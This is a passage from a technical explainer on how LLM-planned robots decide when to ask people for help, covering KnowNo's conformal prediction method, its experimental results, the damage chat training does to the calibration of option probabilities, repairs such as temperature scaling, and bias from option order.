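Here $q_t$ is the probability of the right option at step $t$. If the values are 0.90, 0.45 and 0.70, the score is $1 - 0.45 = 0.55$. The developer sorts the scores of all the tasks and picks a threshold as before.

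During a new task, the robot doesn't know the later probabilities, but it can still apply this threshold one step at a time, because the lowest probability is above the threshold exactly when all of them are. As long as the right option passes, the robot either takes the right action or gets it from the person, so the next scene also follows from correct actions. The guarantee then applies to the whole task at the target rate, such as 85%.

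This usually means more questions at each step. The lowest of three probabilities tends to be lower than the probability at any single step, so the threshold has to be lower too. Long tasks also give the planner more chances to be unsure.

### Requests with several right answers

If someone asks for a soda and both a Coke and a Sprite are on the table, either may be acceptable. In such cases, KnowNo calculates the score from the acceptable option with the highest probability. If the Coke has a probability of 0.5 and the Sprite 0.4, the score is 0.5. The prediction set then contains the most probable acceptable option at the chosen rate, which is enough for the robot to succeed.

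But it doesn't prevent needless questions. With a threshold of 0.34, both sodas pass and the robot asks which one to bring, as it might with two identical plastic bowls. A threshold above 0.5 would prevent such questions, because two options can't both have more than half the probability. But at a strict error level, the threshold can be that high only if the planner's probabilities are very good.

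When a task has several steps and several right answers, the acceptable actions form a tree. A robot that has to pick up three blocks can start with any of them, then choose either of the remaining two. The calibration follows a single branch of this tree, taking the acceptable option with the highest probability at each step. For the guarantee to hold, the person has to follow the same branch when the robot asks for help. Ren and colleagues therefore list the options from most to least probable and ask the person to pick the first acceptable one. If the person picks the yellow block when the blue one is also acceptable and higher on the list, the robot leaves the branch that the calibration covers.

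### How much the guarantee is worth

The coverage guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the probabilities. Even a robot that always lists every option and asks for help would meet any target. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case in which the scores are random noise. Conformal prediction then keeps a random selection of options large enough to reach the target. With five options and a target of 80%, it would keep four on average, so the robot would ask for help nearly all the time.

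Good probabilities therefore reduce the number of questions the robot asks. Conformal prediction can correct for a planner that is consistently overconfident, since the high scores in the calibration set lower the threshold, but it can't make the planner better at distinguishing right options from wrong ones. If wrong options often get as much probability as right ones, any threshold low enough to keep the right ones also keeps many wrong ones.

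KnowNo is also designed to ask as few questions as possible, but the theory only partly supports this. If the option probabilities are the true chances of being right, the method gives the smallest possible prediction sets on average for its coverage. Small sets on average don't always mean few questions. Over two requests, sets of one and three options lead to one question, while two sets of two options lead to two, even though the average size is the same. Ren and colleagues leave a version that minimises the number of questions to future work.

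Coverage is also an average over requests. Suppose three quarters of the requests are clear, and the set contains the right option for 95% of them. The other quarter are ambiguous, and the set contains the right option for only 55%. Overall coverage is $0.75 \times 0.95 + 0.25 \times 0.55 = 85\%$, which meets the target even though the robot does badly on the requests where it most needs help. This is a risk with KnowNo's score, which tends to give hard groups too little coverage and easy groups too much, as Angelopoulos and Bates point out. They describe an alternative called adaptive prediction sets, which adds up the probabilities from the top option down to the right one and uses the total as the score. This method is meant to treat hard cases better, but its sets are larger on average.

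In one trial that Ren and colleagues report, a person asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer without specifying which drawer. The prediction set contained only the top-drawer option, so the robot didn't ask. The person happened to mean the top drawer, so the trial counted as a success. Ren and colleagues attribute the single-option set to the model's bias towards the top drawer. If people mean each drawer equally often, a robot with this bias gets half of these requests wrong without asking, and it can still succeed on 85% of all requests if it does well enough on the others.

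The guarantee also counts all mistakes equally, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as picking the wrong soda. Angelopoulos and Bates point to a broader family of methods, called risk control, for cases where some errors are worse than others. For a robot that can start a fire, accounting for the severity of mistakes seems more important than a few points of average coverage.

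KnowNo's most demanding practical assumption is that future requests come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Ren and colleagues ensured this in their tests by drawing both at random from lists of scenes and requests they had written, but no such list exists for a real kitchen. They envisage a robot collecting its examples from its user, who would say what they really meant. Labelling took the researchers 1.5 hours for a set of single decisions and about 4 hours for 400 tasks with several steps, so the work is manageable, but the household may change afterwards. A new version of the language model or a new prompt also changes the scores and requires a new calibration.

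The description of the scene has to be right too. If the camera software misses the metal bowl, the description includes only the plastic one, so the planner puts nearly all its probability on that bowl and the robot doesn't ask for help. The person also has to answer correctly, and someone tired of being asked may not.

Finally, the robot has to be able to carry out the chosen action. If 85% of its decisions are right and the arm completes any action it attempts 90% of the time, the robot succeeds in about 77% of cases. SayCan multiplies the language model's score for an action by an estimate of the chance that the robot can complete it, while KnowNo calibrates only the choice of action and assumes the robot will complete it.

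## What the KnowNo robots did in simulation and in a kitchen

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a simulated robot arm and on three real setups: an arm that sorted toy food, a mobile robot in an office kitchen, and two arms sharing a table. The planner was PaLM-2L unless stated otherwise, and each setup had its own calibration set of 400 labelled cases.

The simulated arm worked with the same blocks and bowls as in the comparison of letters with sentence probabilities. Each case starts from a precise goal, such as putting the yellow block to the left of the green bowl, but the instruction is worded so that the object, the number or the position is less clear. "Blue" may become "navy", and "thing" can mean either a block or a bowl. "To the left of" may become "next to", which could mean any of four sides.

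### The methods used for comparison

The most obvious alternative to KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues call Simple Set, treats the option probabilities as accurate. It selects options from the most probable down until their total probability exceeds the target, and the robot asks for help if more than one option is selected.

In one of the paper's illustrations, an apple and a dirty sponge are on the counter, and the person says "It is rotten. Can you dispose of it?" Putting the apple in the compost has a probability of 0.56, putting the sponge in the landfill bin 0.20, and putting the apple in the landfill bin 0.12. The other two options share the remaining 0.12. With a target of 80%, Simple Set needs the first three options to get past 0.80, so the robot asks. KnowNo's threshold in the same illustration is 0.21. Only composting the apple passes it, so the robot acts without asking.

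With Simple Set, the robot acts only if the top option's probability alone exceeds the target. With KnowNo, the robot asks a question if a second option also passes the threshold, so leftover probability scattered over several unlikely options doesn't trigger one.

Ensemble Set replaces the option probabilities with a vote. The model chooses a letter 20 times, each time with a different random selection of worked examples in the prompt. An option it picks in 9 of the 20 runs gets a share of 0.45. The method then adds up these shares as Simple Set does. It needs 20 times as much computation per decision.

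Two other methods ask the model to state its uncertainty. In Prompt Set, the model lists the options that could be correct, for example "A, C, D". In Binary, it proposes one action and then labels it "Certain" or "Uncertain". Neither method lets the user choose a success rate, which a user might want to do because some tasks allow less error than others. A surgical robot, for example, should have a much lower tolerance for error than one that cleans a living room (Princeton Engineering, 2024). The last method, No Help, always takes the top option.

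Training might have made Prompt Set and Binary stronger. Ren and colleagues tried it with OpenAI's GPT-3, but its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was very low. Even with thousands of examples, the model fitted the training data without learning the task.

### Blocks and bowls

The researchers set a target success rate of 85% and ran 200 trials per method for each kind of vague instruction. KnowNo's success rate was the closest to the target overall. The other methods missed it by more as the instructions became more ambiguous, from vague objects (the least ambiguous) to vague positions (the most). Prompt Set did worst, succeeding in only 35% of the trials with vague positions. With 200 trials, the standard error for a true rate of 85% is about 2.5 points, so chance could explain a miss of a few points but not Prompt Set's 50-point shortfall.

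The researchers then varied the target to see how much help each method needed for a given success rate. KnowNo needed less help than Simple Set, and the difference grew as ambiguity increased, reaching 24% at some success rates.

Ensemble Set achieved high success with little help when the target was modest. But in some scenes PaLM-2L didn't pick the right option in any of the 20 runs, so that option's share was zero. Raising the target doesn't add such an option to the set, so beyond some point asking more questions didn't increase success. Binary also did well at some success rates, but the user can't adjust it to a different rate, and when the model is uncertain the person gets no list of options to choose from.

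### Sorting toy food

The sorting robot was a single UR5 arm with a suction gripper. Each trial began with three toy foods on the table, and the robot had to put the ones a simulated person liked on a blue plate and the others on a green one. The person had fixed tastes for all 28 toys. The prompt included ten of these tastes, such as liking corn and celery and disliking pretzels and mustard, and PaLM-2L had to guess the rest. The person mostly liked healthy food but disliked peaches.

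The target was to plan the whole task correctly in 75% of trials. To make the comparison fair, Ren and colleagues first used simulation to find the setting at which Simple Set planned as well as KnowNo, a nominal target of 58%. They then ran 50 trials of each method on the real arm.

| Method | Nominal target | Plan right | Task completed | Average set size | Steps with help | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
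| KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 58% | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% | 100% |
| No Help | none | 41% | 38% | none | 0% | 0% |

Both methods have the same planning success by design, so the difference in how much help they needed comes from how they build their sets. That difference is fairly convincing per step, since three items per trial make about 150 decisions for each method. Per trial, it is only 46 trials with help compared with 50, which could easily be luck. Fifty trials are also too few to confirm the guarantee on a real robot, because a result of 76% is compatible with a true rate from about 63% to 86%.

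A user who wanted a 75% success rate would naturally have set Simple Set's threshold to 75%. The robot would then have asked for help at 87% of the steps, which Ren and colleagues call grossly over-conservative. At that setting, Simple Set asks whenever the top option's probability is 0.75 or less, so PaLM-2L gave an option a probability above 0.75 at only 13% of the steps.

This doesn't prove that the probabilities were miscalibrated, since Simple Set would also make a perfectly calibrated planner ask every time if its confidence was always 0.7. But the other results suggest that the probabilities were too low. At the 58% setting, the robot asked at 72% of the steps, so the top option had at most 0.58 in those. It had between 0.58 and 0.75 in roughly another 15%, and more than 0.75 in the remaining 13%. The average confidence was therefore at most about

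$$0.72 \times 0.58 + 0.15 \times 0.75 + 0.13 \times 1 = 0.66.$$

Without help, the robot planned all three steps correctly in 41% of trials. If the steps were equally hard and the mistakes independent, it planned about 74% of the steps correctly, because $0.74^3 \approx 0.41$. PaLM-2L would then have been underconfident by at least 8 percentage points. This estimate is rough, and the gap could vanish if the mistakes were concentrated in a few types of food and so tended to occur together.

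Underconfidence would not be surprising here, because the robot can often start with any of the three items, and the planner may split its probability among several correct moves.

### The office kitchen

In the kitchen, the mobile robot stood at a counter with three objects from a list of 18 drinks, snacks, sponges and bowls. The instructions were of seven kinds, all equally likely:

- plain requests, such as "Bring me a Coke"
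- indirect requests with one answer, such as a request for a healthy fruit when that means the apple
- requests with several acceptable answers, such as any cola
- indirect requests with several acceptable answers, such as "something with a kick", which could be Red Bull or jalapeño chips
- requests that leave the place open, such as "the drawer" when there are two
- requests that could be unsafe, such as putting a bowl on the stove
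- requests with a pronoun that takes common sense to resolve, like the rotten "it" on a counter with an apple and a bottle of water

The target was 85%. To match KnowNo's planning success, the researchers again adjusted Simple Set, this time to a nominal 76%. They also ran KnowNo with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as the planner, without the physical robot.

| Planner and method | Plan right | Task completed | Average set size | Help rate |
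|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2L, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| PaLM-2L, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
| PaLM-2L, No Help | 62% | 51% | none | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, KnowNo | 87% | not tested | 2.50 | 86% |

KnowNo met its 85% target for planning, but the robot finished only 76% of the tasks because it successfully carried out its chosen action only about 86% of the time. For some hard tasks, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, it even had scripted movements and known object positions. The sorting arm was more reliable, with one failed pick in 50 KnowNo trials, but the researchers had put clear tape on toys such as the donut so the gripper could hold them. They had also kept the peanut butter and the meat patty out of the same scene because the camera software confused the two.

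KnowNo avoided some odd questions that Simple Set asked. When the request was "Bring me a bag of chips", Simple Set kept two options: picking up the multigrain chips, and putting the jalapeño chips in the recycling bin. KnowNo kept only the first. Ren and colleagues drew this example from cases where KnowNo acted correctly on its own and Simple Set asked, so it illustrates how KnowNo avoids questions but doesn't show how often it goes wrong.

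### Changing the language model

GPT-3.5 favoured options D and E over A and B, even though the program shuffled the options. KnowNo still met the target success rate, as the theory predicts, so checking that rate alone would not have revealed a problem with the planner. However, the robot asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

A version of PaLM-2L trained to follow instructions did about as well as the original. Its prediction sets were smaller, averaging 1.86 options instead of 2.22, mainly because fewer sets had three or four options. The help rate stayed at 67%, though shorter lists make the robot's questions easier to answer.

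### How much help it took

The two versions of the paper differ on how much KnowNo reduces the need for help. The proceedings version gives 10–15% in its introduction and 10–24% in its discussion, while the September 2023 preprint gives 10–24% in both places. The 24% comes from the simulation, at the success rates where KnowNo's advantage was largest. The better figure to cite for real robots is 14 percentage points, which is how much the help rate fell with both the sorting arm (from 72% to 58% of steps) and the kitchen robot (from 81% to 67% of requests).

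Even with this saving, the robots asked for help far more often than they would have if they had asked only when about to choose wrongly. In the kitchen, KnowNo raised planning success from 62% to 87%. A robot that asked only at those moments would have needed help with about 25% of requests to do the same, but KnowNo asked for help with about 67%. That is roughly 2.7 questions for each mistake avoided, compared with 3.2 for Simple Set. In the sorting task, the robot asked for help in 92% of trials, when 35% would have been enough in principle.

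Most of the kitchen requests also didn't require information that only the person had. Four of the seven kinds had a clear answer or several acceptable ones, and in a fifth, common sense could settle what the pronouns referred to. The other two kinds, requests that didn't specify a place and requests that could be unsafe, made up about 29% of the total. Even if the robot asked about all of these, more than half of its questions were about other requests.

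Asking often is more reasonable when every instruction is ambiguous, as it was for the two arms. Each arm could reach only its own side of the table, and a person might ask for the mango without mentioning which side they were standing on. With a target of 85%, KnowNo planned correctly in 84% of cases and asked in 92%. If every instruction had two equally likely meanings, a robot that didn't ask would be right half the time, so to reach 84% it would have to ask in a share $h$ of cases with

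$$h + 0.5(1-h) = 0.84,$$

which gives $h = 0.68$. No improvement in the planner could bring the help rate below that.

The evidence from physical robots is limited. The two arms ran only ten trials, succeeding in nine and asking for help in nine. The sorting arm ran 50 trials per method, and Ren and colleagues give no number for the kitchen. The sorting task also used a simulated person with fixed tastes, so it couldn't test how well people would answer if a robot asked them for help in nine tasks out of ten.

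## What chat training does to option probabilities

PaLM-2L, the planner in most of the KnowNo tests, had no special training in following instructions, whereas most models that developers use today are chat-tuned. Chat training usually has two stages. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to produce answers that people rate highly, or that a second model predicts people would rate highly. Chat training usually makes a model more accurate on exam questions but makes its option probabilities less reliable.

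OpenAI published the best-known example in March 2023, with calibration plots for GPT-4 on part of the MMLU exam. The base model was almost perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After preference training, the ECE was 0.074, about ten times as high. The plots include all four options of each question, which makes the error look smaller than it would for the top option alone. If a model puts all its probability on one letter and is wrong 20% of the time, its ECE is 0.20 for the top option but 0.10 across all four.

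OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained GPT-4, so outsiders couldn't tell what caused the change. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates two possible causes by testing six models on MMLU in three conditions: the base model, the chat-tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the chat-tuned model with its chat template. The template marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant.

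| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat-tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, chat-tuned with plain prompt | ECE, chat-tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
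| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, the training added 13.1 percentage points to the ECE and the template added another 2.7, so using a plain prompt recovers only a small part of the lost calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering all four options, but their largest values only fit an ECE computed on the top option alone. At 58% accuracy, a model that put all its probability on one letter for each question would have an ECE of about 0.42 for the top option and 0.21 across all four. The table is therefore not directly comparable with OpenAI's figures for GPT-4.

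### Why training for reward favours one option

Suppose a planner faces many similar choices between A and B, and A is right 70% of the time. A base model learns from a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If it gives A a probability of $q$, its average penalty is

$$-0.7 \log q - 0.3 \log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. The penalty is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so it favours calibrated probabilities.

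Now suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. A model that always answers A earns more than one that answers A 70% of the time, so training pushes the probability towards 1 although A is still wrong in 30% of cases. Kadavath and colleagues gave essentially this explanation in 2022: reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions onto the behaviour that earns the most reward. Declining to answer usually earns nothing either. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is the better strategy.

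In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before preference training. If $p$ is the earlier probability of A, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the average rewards for the two answers, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off for two options is

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}.$$

With $p = 0.7$, average rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, and $\beta = 1/3$, the probability of A rises to 0.89. With a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, it rises to 0.99.

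In practice, preference training mostly compares written responses, not option letters. If 70% of people prefer the first of two responses, a trained model often gives it more than 70% of the probability that the two share. Researchers call this preference collapse. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions. They find that the same models put too much probability on one letter, whether or not it is right.

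*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that instruction tuning alone significantly damaged calibration and that preference training afterwards did no significant further harm, so reward can't be the whole explanation. Synthetic training data with a skewed distribution made the damage worse. Instruction tuning may damage calibration because its data shows a single answer to each question, and several passes through a small dataset teach the model to reproduce that answer with near certainty. The study tested early models, and developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, so the relative importance of the two causes may have changed.

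### Fifteen chat models

An overconfident model's probabilities overstate how often it is right, but a robot could still use them if right answers reliably get higher probabilities than wrong ones. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested whether they do in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, using 15 chat-tuned models: 13 open ones, from Falcon 7B to Llama 3.1 70B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

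The questions came from five tests: ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues), MMLU, TruthfulQA, and WinoGrande (working out what a word in a sentence refers to). Plaut and colleagues used up to 6,000 questions from each, with two wordings of the prompt, for a total of 642,210 prompts. They gave no worked examples and asked for only a letter followed by a period. They found the letter in the response and recorded its probability over the whole vocabulary, without rescaling it over the options. In the rare cases with no letter, they counted the answer as wrong and the probability as 0.

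Most models were overconfident. Many were right only 60% of the time on questions where they gave their answer a probability above 0.95. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, computed in ten groups of equal size, ranged from 7.8 percentage points for Falcon 7B to 38.4 for Mistral 7B. Falcon's small gap is not a reason to prefer it, because it answered only 29.4% of the questions correctly.

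More accurate models were not better calibrated. Across the 15 models, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.07, which is compatible with no relationship. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 86.6%, but its calibration error was 16.7 points. Overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 of those points, because GPT-4o was wrong only 13.4% of the time, so it must also have been underconfident on some groups of questions. Llama 3.0 70B and Llama 3.1 70B had similar accuracy, at 78.4% and 80.8%, yet their calibration errors were 22.4 and 9.2 points. Calibration here seems to depend more on the details of training than on how much a model knows.

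More accurate models, however, were generally better at giving their right answers more probability than their wrong ones. The AUROC ranged from 52.5% for Falcon 7B, barely better than guessing, to 84.2% for GPT-4o, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.81. But models with similar accuracy sometimes had very different AUROCs. Mixtral 8x7B, SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo all had an accuracy of 67% to 69%, but their AUROCs were 60.2%, 59.7% and 75.6%. The 15 models also come from only a few families, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. And because Plaut and colleagues couldn't get many base models to answer in the right format, their study alone doesn't show how much of the miscalibration came from chat training.

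### Setting a threshold for an overconfident model

Plaut and colleagues give the example of a model that always assigns its chosen answer a probability of 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. A threshold of 0.85 separates the right answers from the wrong ones, but finding that threshold requires labelled examples.

To see how much this helps, they let the models decline to answer. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost $c$ points, and declining earned 0. With calibrated probabilities, no examples would be necessary. A model with probability $p$ of being right expects $p - c(1-p)$ points, so it should answer whenever

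$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

For $c = 2$, the threshold is about 0.67. An overconfident model that gives 0.95 to answers with a 60% chance of being right would pass this threshold and lose an average of 0.2 points per question.

Plaut and colleagues set each model's threshold using the scores on 20 random questions. With $c = 2$, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score per 100 questions rose from 2.5 to 27.9, Llama 3.1 70B's from 42.5 to 52.0, and GPT-4o's from 59.9 to 61.4. Thresholds from 20 questions worked almost as well as those from half of all the questions. But with $c = 1$, the strongest models gained little or nothing, since a model that is usually right loses many correct answers when it declines. Some of the large gains for weak models are also trivial, because a model with a negative score can reach 0 by never answering.

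For a robot, declining would mean asking a person, which takes some of that person's time. A developer could give each question the robot asks a small negative score and choose the threshold in the same way. Twenty examples are enough to find a useful rule but not to estimate its error rate reliably, and conformal prediction needs larger calibration sets for that.

### Changing the temperature

A developer may still want probabilities that match how often the options are correct, for instance to weigh the risk of a wrong action against the inconvenience of asking a question. One simple fix is to adjust the temperature. Kadavath and colleagues found that their preference-trained models looked very poorly calibrated at first, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three different tests.

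For two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns a probability $q$ into

$$q' = \frac{q^{0.4}}{q^{0.4} + (1-q)^{0.4}},$$

since $1/2.5 = 0.4$. If a planner gives the plastic bowl 0.97 and the metal one 0.03, the plastic bowl is about 32 times as probable. The temperature reduces this ratio to $32.3^{0.4} \approx 4$, so the probabilities become 0.80 and 0.20. A probability of 0.999 falls to 0.94, and 0.60 falls only to 0.54.

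The reward formula suggests why a single temperature can correct so much of the distortion from training. With $\beta = 1/3$, training raised a true chance of 0.70 to 0.89, and a temperature of 2.5 brings it back to 0.69. The correction is less accurate near certainty. Training raises a true chance of 0.95 to 0.996, and the same temperature lowers it too far, to 0.91.

Temperature can also change which of two decisions looks safer, if they have different numbers of plausible options. Suppose the top option in one list has a probability of 0.60 and three others share the rest equally, while another list has two options at 0.55 and 0.45. At a temperature of 2.5, the top options fall to 0.38 and 0.52, so their order reverses. A developer should therefore check the AUROC as well as the ECE after changing the temperature.

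The right temperature also differs between models, and sometimes no temperature calibrates the probabilities well enough. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence GPT-4 stated in words was substantially better calibrated than the model's probabilities, even after temperature scaling.

### More flexible repairs, and where they fail

Two other standard repairs also learn from labelled examples. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, a slope and an offset:

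$$q' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}},$$

where $s$ is the model's original score, such as a difference between logits. The slope $a$ does the work of a temperature, and the offset $b$ moves all the confidences up or down. Isotonic regression makes no assumption about the curve's shape except that it never falls as the original confidence rises. If answers with a confidence between 0.95 and 0.99 are right 60% of the time, it can map that whole range to 0.60.

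*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compared these repairs on three sets of math word problems: GSM8K, SVAMP and the harder GSMHard. Five models wrote out their reasoning before giving a numerical answer, and the researchers measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in that answer. Although the models weren't choosing a letter, their raw confidence was miscalibrated in the same way. Llama 3.1 8B got 35.0% of GSMHard right and had an ECE of 0.622. A fitted temperature lowered the ECE to 0.091, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.064.

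Isotonic regression beat temperature scaling for all 15 combinations of model and test, often with as few as 50 labelled examples. The fitted temperatures ranged from 1.67 to 4.48, so 2.5 doesn't suit every case. Confidences can still be useless even if recalibration gives them a low ECE. Qwen3 4B got 93.8% of GSM8K right, and its raw ECE was 0.062, which is what it would be if every confidence were close to 1. Replacing them all with 0.94 would almost eliminate the ECE without helping a robot decide when to ask.

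Ma and colleagues then fitted a repair in one setting and applied it unchanged in another. The table shows how much the ECE changed compared with no repair, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Repair fitted on | Used on | Isotonic regression | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | −0.209 | −0.083 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | −0.034 | −0.054 |
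| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | +0.242 | −0.011 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | +0.458 | +0.658 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | −0.185 | −0.003 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | −0.527 | −0.318 |

Repairs fitted on easy problems improved both models' calibration on hard ones, while repairs fitted on hard problems usually worsened it on easy ones. The difference is easiest to explain when a model's confidence is always close to 1. A repair can then do no more than lower that confidence to the model's average accuracy on the examples used for fitting. Llama's accuracy was 82% on GSM8K and 35% on GSMHard. A repair fitted on GSM8K would therefore lower its confidence on GSMHard from 100% to 82%, reducing the error from 65 points to 47. A repair fitted on GSMHard would lower its confidence on GSM8K from 100% to 35%, increasing the error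 from 18 points to 47. Similarly, a repair fitted on ambiguous kitchen requests could make a robot ask for clarification of clear ones.

The worst result came from applying Qwen's temperature to Llama on GSM8K, which raised Llama's ECE by 0.658, from 0.166 to about 0.82. That matches Llama's accuracy, so its confidence must have fallen almost to 0. This probably happened because a high temperature spreads probability over the entire vocabulary, and small increases for a hundred thousand tokens can together outweigh the right one. Rescaling limits this effect for option probabilities, since the top one of five letters always keeps at least 0.2. Option probabilities can still be miscalibrated by a correction fitted to another model or an easier set of tasks. Refitting after such a change often takes only 50 new examples.

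### Training the calibration back in

A developer can also train the model further instead of adjusting its output. Xiao and colleagues fine-tune a preference-trained model to predict the right letter on multiple-choice questions from a particular field, such as medicine. In one version, the model also learns to predict the words of the question, which is meant to strengthen its knowledge of the field. Their methods reduced the ECE from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51%, depending on the model and how its developers had aligned it.

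Training too long for accuracy can bring the overconfidence back. To address this, Xiao and colleagues add a second term to the training objective. They group the questions by the model's confidence, measure the accuracy in each group, and train the confidences towards those accuracies, repeating this as the model changes. They argue that above some level of accuracy a model can't be perfectly calibrated, so the developer has to trade accuracy against calibration. This limit is less strict if only the top option matters, because a model that always gives its top option a probability equal to its average accuracy has an ECE of 0, however accurate it is.

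*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) more directly compares three ways of training Qwen3 4B on the same data: imitation, reinforcement learning, and direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The imitation-trained model had an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. Reinforcement learning also narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but by raising accuracy rather than correcting the confidence. Since Qwen3 had already gone through reinforcement learning, the imitation result suggests that later imitation training can undo the damage to calibration.

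Instruction tuning also trains a model by imitation, yet the 2023 finding was that it harms calibration. The difference probably lies in the data. Training on labelled questions from the right field, including ones that are hard for the model, penalizes each confident mistake, while general instruction data does little to keep the letter probabilities calibrated. For a household robot, the matching data would be requests paired with the actions people wanted.

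### Confidence in the model's own answers

Chat training also affects P(True), the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. Gemma 3 27B's ECE on this measure rose from 0.043 in the base model to 0.318 in the chat-trained model with the chat template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was the position of the answer in the conversation. A chat template explicitly marks some text as the assistant's, unlike the plain prompts that Kadavath and colleagues used.

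To test this, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options for every MMLU question twice, once as the assistant's answer and once inside the user's message, and asked the model whether the answer was correct. P(True) was 15.8 percentage points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and the ECE was 9.8 points higher. The effect was even larger when the model expressed its confidence in words, such as "high" or "very low". It also appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose P(True) rose by 7.6 points.

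The experiment shows that labeling an answer as the assistant's raises confidence, but not that models recognize their own work, because the researchers inserted all four options themselves, including ones the model would never have chosen. The wording of the prompts also differed slightly between conditions. For example, when the researchers asked for a percentage, they referred to "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other.

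Even so, robot developers can use the finding as a precaution without retraining the model. When a planner proposes "put the metal bowl in the microwave", they can send the proposal back in a user's message before the planner judges whether the action is right. The confidences remain too high, however. Only one of the four options is correct, so the confidences for a question should add up to 100%. With the options in the user's message, they added up to between about 135% and 243%, depending on how the researchers asked, compared with 198% to 315% in the assistant's turn.

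## How option order, letters and prompt format change the probabilities

Changing only the order of the options can change a model's answer. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues studied this in 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023). In one test, they moved every MMLU question's right answer to the same letter and measured accuracy again.

| Model | Original order | Right answer at A | At B | At C | At D |
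|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon 40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

Llama 30B's accuracy rose 15 percentage points when the right answer was always A and fell 12 when it was always D. Falcon was most accurate when the right answer was always D. With every right answer at A, Llama beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was 14 points better in the original order. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are out of date, but answer position still affects newer models to varying degrees.

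The letter a model will favour is hard to predict. Models from the same family, trained on the same data, favoured different letters. Llama 30B tended to avoid C when the prompt had no worked examples and to favour it when there were five.

### Letter or position

In an ordinary list, the first option is also labelled A, so a preference for A could be for the letter or for the position. Zheng and colleagues separated the two in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They measured bias as the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the four possible positions of the right answer. On MMLU, this was 5.5 points in the ordinary format and 5.1 when they shuffled the labels, so that the list might run B, D, A, C. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the labels and had the model write out its chosen option. Most of this model's bias therefore seems to come from the letters.

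Removing the labels also changes how the model answers, so the test doesn't perfectly isolate their effect. The result also varied between models. In Llama 30B, much of the bias remained without labels, and in two Llama 2 models it grew slightly on some exams.

Simple changes to the prompt didn't remove the bias. It was 3.8 points with numbers as labels, 6.8 with lower-case letters and 8.1 with letters in parentheses. Telling the model that the options were in random order left the bias at 6.1 points.

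### Averaging over orders

Suppose that, without any bias toward a letter, a planner would give the plastic bowl a probability of 0.60 and the metal one 0.40. The odds for the plastic bowl would be 1.5 to 1. If a bias toward A triples the odds of whichever bowl has that letter, the odds for the plastic bowl rise to 4.5 to 1 when it is A and fall to 0.5 to 1 when it is B.

| Order | Plastic bowl | Metal bowl |
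|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl is A, metal bowl is B | 0.82 | 0.18 |
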